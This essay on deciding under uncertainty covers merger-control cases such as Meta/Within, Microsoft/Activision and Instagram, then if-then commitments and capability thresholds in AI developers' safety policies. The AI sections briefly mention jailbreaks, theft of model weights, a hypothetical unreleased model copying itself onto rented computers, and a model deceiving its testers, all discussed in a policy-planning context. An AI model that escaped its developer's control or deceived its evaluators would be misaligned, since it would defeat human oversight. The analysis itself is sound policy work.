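A start-up with no sales has no market share, so buying it leaves the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration unchanged, however good its product. Even a firm with 60 per cent of a market could buy a rival with 0.8 per cent and raise the index by only 96 points. When a product is free, an authority can count users instead of revenue, but a product that has not launched has no users to count. The index also stays the same when a powerful firm from outside a market buys the market's leader, because the buyer has no share to add. The FTC faced this problem when Meta sought to buy a maker of virtual reality workouts.

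### Meta and Within

Within made Supernatural, a virtual reality (VR) fitness app that cost $18.99 a month. Meta, which makes VR headsets, agreed to buy the company in 2021. Meta had no dedicated fitness app, so the purchase would not reduce the number of current competitors. The FTC argued that the purchase would remove a future competitor, because Meta would have built a fitness app if it could not buy Within. American lawyers call this theory "actual potential competition".

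The FTC asked a federal court to halt the deal while the agency held its own trial. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms Inc., et al* (2023), Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused.

The case shows how little there is to measure in a young market. Economists often define a market by asking whether a single seller of all the products in it could profitably raise the price by about 5 per cent or would lose too many customers. Supernatural had never changed its price, so the FTC's economist had no record of how customers reacted to price changes and commissioned a survey of 150 users. More than two dozen of them claimed to regularly use all 27 fitness products on the list. Davila doubted the survey and defined the market from other evidence, such as Meta's own descriptions of the apps and the fact that their users were older and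 more often women than other VR users.

The market shares depended heavily on what the economist counted. By revenue, Supernatural had 82.4 per cent of the market and the HHI was 6,917. By monthly users, the HHI was 3,377, and with a wider list of apps it fell to 2,098, a level the guidelines of the time classed as only moderately concentrated. Every app was less than five years old, and several companies were willing to lose money in the hope of being bought. Davila was still inclined to treat the market as concentrated, because newcomers had gained very little share.

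The FTC lost on its prediction about Meta. Earlier rulings had disagreed about how convincing such a prediction had to be. One appeals court had required "strict proof", another had asked whether the buyer "would likely" have entered the market, and the FTC itself had once demanded "clear proof". Davila chose "reasonable probability", by which he meant a likelihood noticeably above 50 per cent. He noted that the theory required many inferences. A judge had to compare a future with the merger to one without it, and work out what Meta would have done if the merger had not happened.

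Meta had the engineers and the money, having spent over $12.4 billion on VR in its latest financial year, but it lacked a studio for filming workouts and people who could create them. The FTC suggested that Meta could hire experts or find a partner, which Davila considered speculation. Meta's motives were also unclear, because good fitness apps would help it sell headsets whether or not it made them itself.

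Because this evidence was inconclusive, Davila turned to Meta's internal plans. A strategy paper from March 2021 listed five options: buy Within, buy another developer, turn Meta's music game Beat Saber into a fitness app with a partner such as Peloton, give outside developers more money, or do nothing. Building a new app from scratch was not among them. The Beat Saber idea had one main champion, and another executive called attempts to get a fitness version made a "perpetual white whale quest". Davila found that the idea had lost momentum about two months before Meta began pursuing Within.

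The FTC dropped its challenge less than a month later (Moiseyev, Hardesty and Williams, 2023, *What the FTC's Loss in the Meta/Within Transaction Means for the Future*). On this record Davila's finding seems reasonable, but a careful company could easily exploit his method. If executives never write down a plan to compete, the government has less to show a judge. Davila saw this danger and declined to require such plans in every case, because that would reward companies for rushing into a merger without exploring alternatives. But he relied on them where the other evidence was weak, as it usually will be in young markets.

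Under this theory, the FTC has to prove both that Meta had a feasible way to enter the market and that its entry had a substantial likelihood of improving competition. Suppose a judge requires a probability of at least 60 per cent for each. The FTC would meet that standard with 60 per cent on each, although the chance that consumers would lose a useful competitor is only 36 per cent. It would fail if the chance of entry were 45 per cent and entry were nearly certain to help, even though the combined chance would be almost 45 per cent. Neither requirement depends on how much consumers would lose.

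The law firm Weil notes that the government has lost almost all of its actual potential competition cases. An article on ProMarket, a website about competition policy, argues for a simpler test. The government would have to prove that the market was highly concentrated, that few others were entering, and that the buyer could have entered by itself. Under that test, Meta's lack of a studio would still have damaged the FTC's case, but its lack of a written plan would have mattered much less.

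### The standards in Britain and the European Union

Britain sets a lower threshold for investigating a merger in depth than for blocking it. As the British government's note to the OECD explains, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) first asks whether there is a "realistic prospect" that a merger will substantially lessen competition. British courts have interpreted this as a prospect that is more than fanciful. A merger that meets this test can go to a second phase, in which a group of independent experts investigates in depth and decides whether the merger is more likely than not to substantially lessen competition.

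A 20 per cent chance of serious harm can therefore justify months of investigation, but if the investigators still put the chance at 20 per cent afterwards, they have to clear the merger. The lower threshold for opening an investigation gives the CMA time to gather evidence, which is useful when the evidence exists. It helps less when the uncertainty is about what a start-up will become in five years, because a longer investigation may not reduce that uncertainty.

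European Union courts have disagreed over whether the standard should be higher. In 2016 the European Commission blocked a merger between Three and O2 that would have cut the number of British mobile networks from four to three. The EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2020, and the Court of Justice overturned that judgment in July 2023, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright recounts. In its ruling, *CK Telecoms*, the Court of Justice held that the Commission has to show that harm is more likely than not, rather than a "strong probability" of harm. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the court reasoned that the Commission often has to make complex economic predictions, so it can't be expected to meet a particularly high standard.

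The court also held that the same standard applies to clearing a merger as to blocking one. Calisti (2024), in *Of Balance in Mergers*, describes this as a principle of neutrality. Neither the company nor the Commission starts with an advantage, although the merger goes ahead if the Commission misses its deadline. This neutrality would be sensible if wrongly blocking a merger always did about as much harm as wrongly clearing one. *CK Telecoms* removed an extra hurdle for the Commission, but an unlikely harm still falls short of the threshold, even if it would be very large.

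### Microsoft, Activision and cloud gaming

An authority can meet the ordinary standard in a young market if the market has begun to form. In January 2022 Microsoft announced that it would buy Activision Blizzard, the publisher of *Call of Duty*, for $68.7 billion. Most people played such games on a console or a computer, and far fewer used cloud gaming, in which a distant server runs the game and streams it to the player's screen. Google had just closed its own service, Stadia, when the CMA blocked the deal in April 2023 because of its likely effect on cloud gaming.

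The CMA had more evidence than the FTC had in the Within case. It estimated that Microsoft already had 60 to 70 per cent of cloud gaming worldwide, and that the number of British users had more than tripled in two years. Microsoft also owned Xbox, Windows and a large network of data centres. The CMA had to predict how a company already in the market would use something it was about to own, and it predicted that Microsoft would keep Activision's games for its own service. A more speculative part of the forecast concerned Activision, which did not offer its newest games on cloud services at the time. The CMA had to conclude that it would have started to do so without the merger.

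The European Commission shared the concern about cloud gaming but approved the deal in May 2023, after Microsoft promised ten years of free licences that would let people stream Activision's games on rival services. The CMA had rejected a similar promise because it did not want to supervise fixed terms in a market whose business models might soon change. In July, a US judge refused to halt the deal. Microsoft then offered the CMA a new version, in which Ubisoft, another games publisher, would acquire the right to stream Activision's games everywhere outside the European Economic Area, including in Britain. The CMA cleared this version in October.

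The authorities in London and Brussels made similar forecasts, so they disagreed mostly about the remedy. Under the cost-loss rule, a milder restriction is worthwhile at a lower probability of harm. Blocking a $68.7 billion merger to protect a tiny market required a lot of confidence in the forecast, while transferring the streaming rights to Ubisoft required less because Microsoft could still have the rest of Activision. But either remedy makes the original forecast impossible to check. Because Ubisoft has the streaming rights, nobody will find out whether Microsoft would have withheld the games.

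### The balance of harms

In 2018 the British government asked the Digital Competition Expert Panel, led by Barack Obama's former chief economic adviser Jason Furman, to review competition in digital markets. In *Unlocking digital competition* (2019), the panel reported that Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft had made more than 400 acquisitions in ten years. No authority had blocked any of them, and the panel concluded that some probably should have been blocked.

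That conclusion is plausible, but the count alone is weak support for it, because clearing all 400 deals would have been correct if they had all been harmless. The panel did not reassess the deals one by one, and it thought most were harmless or good for consumers. Its stronger argument was that the legal test is based on how likely harm is and gives too little weight to how large the harm would be.

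The panel proposed that the CMA should weigh both, in what it called a "balance of harms". Suppose a merger has a 20 per cent chance of removing an important future competitor, at a loss to consumers of 1,000. Otherwise it will improve the start-up's product, at a gain of 100. On average,

expected loss = 0.2 × 1,000 = 200

expected gain = 0.8 × 100 = 80

The merger does more harm than good on average, so the CMA should block it. But under the existing test the CMA would have to clear it, because a good outcome is four times as likely as a bad one.

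More generally, let p be the probability of harm, H the size of the harm, and B the benefit if the merger turns out well. Blocking is right when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to

p > B/(B + H)

This is the cost-loss rule in another form. A false positive loses B and a false negative loses H. The table shows how far the threshold falls as the harm grows.

| Size of the harm compared with the benefit | Block if the probability of harm is above |
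|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times as large | 25% |
| 10 times as large | 9% |
| 100 times as large | 1% |

The "more likely than not" standard is right only in the first row, where the two kinds of mistake do equal harm. It would also prevent the agency in the opening example from stopping the AI model's release, since none of its advisers put the probability of a disaster above 5 per cent.

The Digital Competition Expert Panel did not fully apply its own reasoning. It said the new test would only add to the mergers that the CMA could block. But suppose a merger has a 60 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100 and a 40 per cent chance of bringing a gain of 1,000. The expected gain of 400 exceeds the expected loss of 60, so a true balance would favour clearing the merger. The panel would have kept the existing rule for such cases, on the ground that a merger shown to lessen competition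 substantially can be presumed harmful.

### Objections to the proposal

The CMA would have needed to estimate the scale of the harm, H, which is often harder to judge than its likelihood, p. For a small photo-sharing app, H would depend on how many people might one day use it as a social network, and on how much competition would have improved privacy or lowered advertising prices. Anyone who wants to block a purchase can describe the start-up as the next Facebook, and a large enough H will outweigh almost any doubt about p. The panel acknowledged that the CMA's decisions might become more challenging, but pointed out that governments already weigh likelihood and scale, using both numbers and judgement, when they decide on public health measures and large building projects.

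The purchase price is one clue to the size of the stakes. The panel recommended that the CMA look closely at deals in which a buyer pays far more than a start-up's sales seem to justify. Such a price reflects the forecast of a buyer with money at risk, but it is ambiguous evidence because the buyer might want to remove a threat or might expect to make the product much more valuable.

Start-ups and their investors worried that making it harder to sell to larger companies could reduce funding for new ones. Uber told the panel that the chance of such a sale is an important part of the return investors expect. The panel thought the effect would be negligible because most sales would still go through. But the concern led it to reject a stronger proposal, which would have required large digital companies to prove that each acquisition was harmless.

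The best-known estimate of how often companies buy a rival to shut it down comes from the drug industry, where researchers can follow a project from one stage of testing to the next and see whether it stops. The economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma found that buyers were more likely to abandon acquired drug projects that overlapped with their own products than those that did not. From the difference, they estimated that at least 5.3 per cent of the acquisitions were "killer acquisitions", made to end a competing project.

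*The Furman Report is a Flimsy Basis for a New UK Competition Policy* (2020), a post on the blog Truth on the Market, doubts that an authority could reduce this figure without also rejecting more mergers that are good for consumers. It adds that drugs and digital products differ in too many ways for the estimate to be much of a guide to technology companies. The second point is fair. A technology company may also buy a rival and keep its product alive but let it stagnate, which a count of abandoned projects would miss.

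The first point depends on how well an authority can tell harmful acquisitions from ordinary ones. If it cannot tell them apart at all, and each has a 5.3 per cent chance of harm, blocking them all would be worthwhile only if a killer acquisition did about eighteen times as much damage as an ordinary one did good (94.7 ÷ 5.3 ≈ 18). That is a strong argument against a general ban but a weaker one against a balance of harms, which an authority would apply to one merger at a time. A finding that the start-up's product overlaps with the buyer's, or that the price is unusually high, could raise the probability of harm for that merger well above 5.3 per cent.

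Parliament never adopted the balance of harms. A government taskforce instead proposed separate merger rules for the most powerful digital companies, as the UK government's *The SMS regime* sets out. The taskforce wanted to let the CMA block these companies' mergers on a realistic prospect of harm. Oxera's *Assessment of proposals for an SMS merger regime in the UK* (2021) points out that this lower standard of proof departed from the Furman review. It would have been simpler to apply, but it would have lowered the threshold by the same amount for a minor harm as for an enormous one. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 requires designated companies to tell the CMA about their larger acquisitions before completing them, which resembles another of the Furman panel's recommendations, but it left the standard for blocking a merger at more likely than not.

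### Facebook and Instagram

The panel's main example of the problem was Facebook's purchase of Instagram for $1 billion in 2012, when Instagram had thirteen employees and no revenue. The Office of Fair Trading, the CMA's predecessor, cleared the deal after a first-phase review, and the FTC also let it through. The panel thought the British review could have gone deeper, given the price and what the business press was writing about Facebook's motives. But it thought a full investigation might well have ended the same way, because nobody could have shown in 2012 that Instagram would probably become a rival social network.

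Instagram became one of the largest social networks in the world. In December 2020 the FTC sued to undo the purchase, along with Facebook's later purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp. It sued under a different law, which required it to prove that the company, now called Meta, was a monopoly. After a six-week trial, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025), he concluded that Meta does not currently have monopoly power because it competes with TikTok and YouTube.

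By then there was plenty to measure. The law firm Baker Botts describes how Boasberg used natural experiments, including a failure of Meta's services in 2021 and India's ban on TikTok, to see where people went when an app became unavailable. People moved between the companies' apps, which suggested that the apps competed. But that evidence concerned the boundaries of the present market. Boasberg decided the case on that point, so he did not rule on whether buying Instagram had harmed competition.

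The FTC announced in January 2026 that it would appeal. It argues that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta was a monopoly when the FTC sued, not when the case came to trial more than four years later (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). The American Antitrust Institute (2026) supports the appeal and criticises the weight Boasberg gave to Meta's own experiments on how users divide their time. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free markets, has filed a brief on Meta's side. In October, the FTC was still pressing the appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

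These events give sceptics of forecasting some support. Anyone who predicted in 2012 that buying Instagram would leave Facebook without serious competition would have failed to foresee TikTok, which did not exist yet. Regulators who block a deal based on a ten-year forecast will often be wrong about which products and companies will matter by then.

These events are at least as much of a problem for anyone who prefers to wait. Researchers had counted enough deaths to estimate the risk from benzene seven years after the Supreme Court struck down the limit on it, but thirteen years after Facebook bought Instagram, nobody can observe what an independent Instagram would have become, because the purchase removed the only way to find out. Facebook's money and expertise may have made Instagram what it is, or Instagram may have grown just as fast alone and forced Facebook to improve. The panel, writing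 seven years after the purchase, declined to say whether the authorities should have blocked it.

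## The case for setting triggers in advance: if-then commitments for AI

A merger authority has to predict how a market will change and roughly when, and the Instagram case shows how wrong such a prediction can be. An if-then commitment leaves the timing open. A developer or a legislature decides in advance that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and that the developer will delay the model if those safeguards are not ready.

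Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, made the case for them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. People disagree sharply about whether AI will soon be able to help terrorists build biological weapons, but they can support the same commitment because it requires safeguards only if that capability appears. Someone who expects the capability within a year should welcome the commitment because it will soon bring in strong safeguards, and someone who thinks it will never appear can accept the commitment because it will cost little more than some tests.

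People who think the danger is huge and imminent may find this compromise too lax, because Karnofsky accepts that no test can fully rule out a dangerous capability. The two sides must also agree on what counts as having the capability, which has turned out to be the hardest part.

### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could act as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. A model that could answer questions throughout the project and diagnose mistakes from photographs of the work would give that expertise to anyone who could use the model.

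The commitment starts with a trigger capability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. In the example, a model reaches the tripwire when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky suggests imagining a college-educated person with about $50,000 and six months but no relevant expertise, and treating anything above 10 per cent as a substantial chance.

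The required safeguards depend on how that person might get the advice. They might jailbreak the model by wording requests so that it ignores its training to refuse. The developer may therefore release the model only in a form that reliably denies this help to a determined attacker. The person might also steal the model's weights and remove the refusals, so the developer must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to reach them. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not release the model or even keep it.

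The developer then needs tests. Ideally, researchers would ask ordinary people to build the weapon with the model's help and compare them with a group that had only textbooks and a search engine. Nobody can do this safely, but researchers can approximate it with a harmless organism that presents similar difficulties. Such trials are slow and expensive. Researchers can also have a human expert play the part of the model in a chat, see where the advice makes the most difference, and turn the conversations into quick automated tests. When Karnofsky wrote, most developers used something simpler, such as questions about biology.

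Simple tests are informative mainly when a model fails them. Answering questions is easier than coaching a novice through a weapons project, so a model that answers badly is probably well short of the trigger. Good results are harder to interpret, because the model might be dangerous or might only know a lot of biology, but this mattered little while models were failing the tests.

The commitment also needs a margin between the warning line and the trigger, because models improve between tests and testers may at first underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, called for a sixfold margin in "effective compute", which is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer tests its models each time effective compute grows fourfold, a model just below the warning line at one test could have almost four times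 that line's effective compute by the next, which is still below the sixfold trigger. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that it could not predict one with confidence using its existing techniques. It replaced the number with a general requirement to estimate how fast models would improve.

### How developers word their thresholds

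In 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. Developers call the triggers "capability thresholds". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording used by three leading developers. The table summarises the biology thresholds, with Anthropic's taken from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
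|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | The model could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without human help |
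| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | None |

The lower thresholds describe much the same danger but require different evidence. OpenAI's depends on what the model can do for a novice, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow, so a model could cross one but not the other. None of the three defines how much help is "significant" or "meaningful".

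OpenAI's comparison with 2021 matters because a fixed baseline captures small increases that add up. If a developer instead compared each new model with the best one already on sale, ten models in a row could each add a little help without any of them crossing the threshold.

### What changed in version 3 of Anthropic's policy

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. The commitment applied whatever other developers did. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the policy's most significant update yet.

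The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models.

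Anthropic still promises, in two situations, to delay models that could replace its whole research staff or are plausibly helping to double the pace of AI progress. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor. The second is when all competitors with models this capable can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. It may pause in other circumstances but does not promise to.

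Karnofsky had anticipated competition and suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause for it. The argument is reasonable, but the change makes the triggers much less useful. Under the old policy, an outsider could work out what should happen when a model crossed a threshold. For the most capable models, that now depends partly on what competitors are doing, which Anthropic expects it often won't have enough information to determine. The change matters less for the lower biology threshold, where Anthropic still plans to keep its existing protections and expects to meet its own industry recommendation.

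In exchange, the public gets more information. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk, given competitors' models.

### Turning safeguards on as a precaution

By 2025 the best models were passing the simple biology tests. Anthropic reported in its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 that it could not rule out the model giving novices substantial help towards a weapon. In May it released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. These include software that screens conversations for dangerous content, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and better protection against theft of the weights.

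In July 2025 OpenAI took the same approach with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the agent as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.

This kind of precautionary activation has since become routine at Anthropic. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the lower threshold in July 2026, and later did the same with Claude Sonnet 5.5, releasing it with the same protections. The higher threshold is now the difficult one. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, and found that most of Anthropic's case depended on the model's failure to show strategic judgement and expert-level ideas when people tested it.

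Precautionary activation shifts the burden of proof to the developer. In Karnofsky's example, the safeguards become mandatory when a model has the capability, so an inconclusive test could leave them off. Under precautionary activation, an inconclusive test leaves them on until the developer shows that the model is safely below the threshold. Unlike a drug company, an AI developer that fails to show this can still release the model with extra safeguards, and it judges the evidence itself.

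The weak standard of proof makes sense when safeguards are cheap. If safeguards cost 1 and would prevent half of a loss of 1,000, they are worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 0.2 per cent, and few developers could show that it is lower. Anthropic (2026) reports that it introduced ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, but this may not hold for later levels. It cites a RAND report which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A commitment that required such security whenever nobody could rule out a danger would amount to a ban.

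Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act. That mostly did not happen, because the results fell into what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a study ends, developers have more powerful models.

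A developer can choose to act on this sort of doubt, but an agency usually can't force an unwilling developer to do so. If the agency must show that a model has probably crossed a threshold, the result that led Anthropic to add safeguards would not be enough. It would be enough if the law adopted the developers' own standard and required safeguards whenever nobody could rule out the capability.

### Training compute as a trigger

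Lawmakers have often chosen a trigger that is easier to measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations such as additions and multiplications). California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and bills in Congress use a threshold ten times as high, 10²⁶.

A developer can calculate this number before it starts training:

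operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40 per cent of their capacity. Together they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the training run would pass the European threshold after about two weeks and the American one after about 145 days. The developer has to arrange for the chips and electricity well in advance, so it will usually know which laws will apply. But nobody can test a model's capabilities until it is at least partly trained.

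The AI Act uses compute as a proxy for risk, much as merger law uses market share, and it likewise lets a developer present evidence that its model does not pose the presumed risk. But the relationship between compute and risk is already changing.

One reason is that algorithms improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, the rate Anthropic uses as an example, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations to train today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. An equally capable model would fall below the American thresholds almost at once and below the European one by the third year. A legislature could lower its threshold, but the law would then cover more models that do nothing dangerous.

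Training compute also leaves out the computation that a model uses after training. Anterola and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents attempted a simulated attack on a company's network. The agents performed up to 59 per cent better when their budget was raised from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The threshold can also miss specialised tools for designing proteins, which may need much less computation than a general-purpose model and could be more useful to someone trying to develop a new biological agent.

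These weaknesses matter less if the response is mild. Requiring a developer to register or test a large model is a small burden compared with blocking its release, so a rough proxy is good enough. With a compute threshold, the agency in the opening example could have learned about the model months before the final week and had time to arrange more tests, though the threshold could not have shown whether the model would help a novice build a weapon.

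### Deriving thresholds from expected harm

None of these triggers states how much risk is too much. Anterola and colleagues try to work this out for cyber attacks and biological weapons. For each type of attack, they calculate

expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that one succeeds, and h is the harm from a success. They compare the result with and without the AI model, then adjust it for how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, access for vetted customers counts as less, and publishing the weights can count as more.

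The cyber attack analysis starts from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. Under the analysis's central assumptions, giving the public access to a model that capable would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. To bring the added harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 per cent of public access (1 ÷ 67.9).

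The researchers call the calculation illustrative, and it should be treated only as that. They chose the success rates, the number of extra attacks and the effects of restricting access themselves. About $50 billion of the total comes from phishing and other low-skill crime. AI can also help defenders against these crimes, but the central estimate leaves out that help. Without these crimes, the total would still be about $18 billion. The $1 billion limit does not fit the total well, because it comes from California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which concerns a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small crimes. A limit on harm also leaves out what the public would gain from the model, which the cost-loss rule would include in C.

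Under the proposed trigger for cyber attacks, a developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete the simulated attack at all within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, regardless of the dollar figures. No model released before 2026 had completed it within that budget.

For biology the researchers give no estimate of expected harm, because they have no usable record for N, P or h. They treat P as a chain of stages, including planning, obtaining materials, production and delivery, and multiply the chances of success. Here is an invented example:

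| | Planning | Materials | Production | Delivery | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 0.025% |
| AI makes planning certain | 100% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 0.05% |
| AI also improves production | 100% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.5% |

A model that answers every planning question only doubles the chance of success, while one that also helps with production raises it twentyfold. Tests have mostly measured the early stages. The researchers lack expert estimates of how much AI helps with the later stages. They also lack a test of the whole chain that several organisations have validated and that is still hard enough to distinguish between models. They add that an attacker may have several ways to obtain materials, so treating each stage as a single obstacle can understate the danger.

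They describe the trigger they would use if those estimates existed. Experts would give a range for each stage, and a computer would combine the ranges in many simulations. Safeguards might become mandatory if AI doubled the chance of success in at least a tenth of the simulations. This is a much weaker standard of proof than "more likely than not", which is appropriate when the harm is severe. But a doubling from 0.025 per cent and a doubling from 5 per cent would count equally, so the trigger would still need an estimate of the starting point.

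### Thresholds that move

Critics complain that developers loosen their thresholds as models approach them, and Anthropic's record offers some support for this. In 2024 it decided that a model's ability to operate autonomously would lead to more tests instead of stricter safeguards. It also lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped cyber attacks as a category.

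The higher biology threshold is a harder case. It used to cover a model that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert support. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met that description, read literally, but argued that the wording did not match the danger it had in mind. The next month it changed the threshold to cover a model that could replace world-leading specialists. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic called this a clarification, not a substantive change. The new wording sets a higher bar, though it may also describe the danger better.

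Other changes added thresholds. Anthropic added one in 2024 for AI that speeds up AI research, and one in 2025 for AI that helps state weapons programmes. It also publishes a log of its revisions, which lets critics list them. Still, an outsider usually can't tell whether a developer is correcting a badly written threshold or avoiding an inconvenient result.

One proposed remedy is a "retroactive" commitment. Developers would ask what they would have promised several years ago, had they known what today's models could do, and act as if they had promised it. For example, if people in 2020 would have wanted a pause once a model seemed to deceive its testers, developers should pause now. This would counter the tendency to get used to each new capability. But nobody can establish what people would have promised in 2020, and some of those promises would have relied on poor tests. A milder rule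 would keep the old threshold in force until an outside body approved the new one, and require the developer to publish how its latest model performed under both.

### Companies as their own judges

Developers also decide which thresholds to have. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified it as "High" for cyber attacks, added safeguards and set up a programme for vetted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released the same month, succeeded in three of ten attempts at first and in six of ten in a later evaluation, but Anthropic's policy required no response because it no longer had a cyber threshold. California's law does little to correct this. According to Anterola and colleagues, it penalises developers only for breaking their own frameworks, so a developer can reduce its risk of a penalty by committing to less.

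At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve it if the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous. Outside experts must review the assessment only in certain cases, such as when it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can also ask for a review.

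Karnofsky saw voluntary promises as prototypes that companies would test and regulators could turn into rules once they proved practical, perhaps about two years later. He never expected them to withstand a large commercial opportunity. On that view, the experiment has half succeeded. Developers have shown that they can run safeguards such as ASL-3 on products with very many users, so a legislature would have something practical to require. But developers have not produced a biology threshold that an outsider can check.

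### Dangers that nobody has foreseen

A developer can write a threshold only for a danger that someone has thought of. Mengesha and colleagues see this as a general weakness of planning around a few chosen threats. Twelve of the fifteen scenarios that the United States once used for national emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed what the government prepared to do. Mengesha and colleagues credit if-then commitments with settling who must act, and how, without having to predict when. But they warn that disagreement over whether a model has crossed a threshold can block joint action, as similar disputes have in climate negotiations.

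Karnofsky replies that some safeguards work against many dangers. Better security for a model's weights, for example, would help whether a thief wanted to make a weapon or attack a power grid. He also accepts that triggers suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. For gradual harms, he recommends noticing problems and reacting to them, much as drug regulators do.

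Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments prepare for a wider range of events, as different from one another as possible. They describe each event by three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, which gives eight combinations for each type of threat. For example, an unreleased model might copy itself onto rented computers. Officials can ask now who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether it could legally order the cloud company to shut the machines down. They may discover that no agency has that power. This preparation would not replace triggers, because it helps only after something has gone wrong.

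## Which mistake costs more, acting too early or too late

An agency that stops an AI model's release this week can allow it next month. The cost-loss rule leaves this out because it treats the decision as made once, with the information available at the time. If better information is coming, a choice the agency can undo has extra value, because the agency can revise it when the information arrives. Economists call this option value, and both sides of the argument about precaution rely on it.

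### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the idea for wild land that people could develop but never restore. Suppose a government is considering a dam that would bring a net gain of 100 if the valley is ordinary and a net loss of 80 if it contains something irreplaceable, and the two are equally likely. Building now is worth 10 on average (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80). But if a survey will settle the question within a year, and a year's delay costs 5, waiting and building only if the valley is ordinary is worth 45 on average (0.5 × 100 − 5). The government should therefore wait, even though building now would bring a gain on average. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

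Uncertainty and irreversibility give waiting this extra value only if the decision-maker has a chance to learn something in the meantime, as the OECD points out. Economists have also found that the result can fail when the choice is how much to build instead of whether to build. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the result holds more widely than most people recognise, though not if people strongly dislike uneven consumption over time. Stopping or allowing a release is a yes-or-no choice, so the original result fits it fairly well.

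People who favour precaution would hold a model back until they know more, because nobody can reverse a pandemic or recall a model's published weights. People who favour waiting to regulate apply the same reasoning to the regulation, which may also be irreversible. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, showed that a company should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the value of the information it could gain by waiting. A regulation that nobody will repeal resembles such an investment, and so does the equipment that companies buy to comply with it. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, lists both altered ecosystems and sunk investments as irreversible changes.

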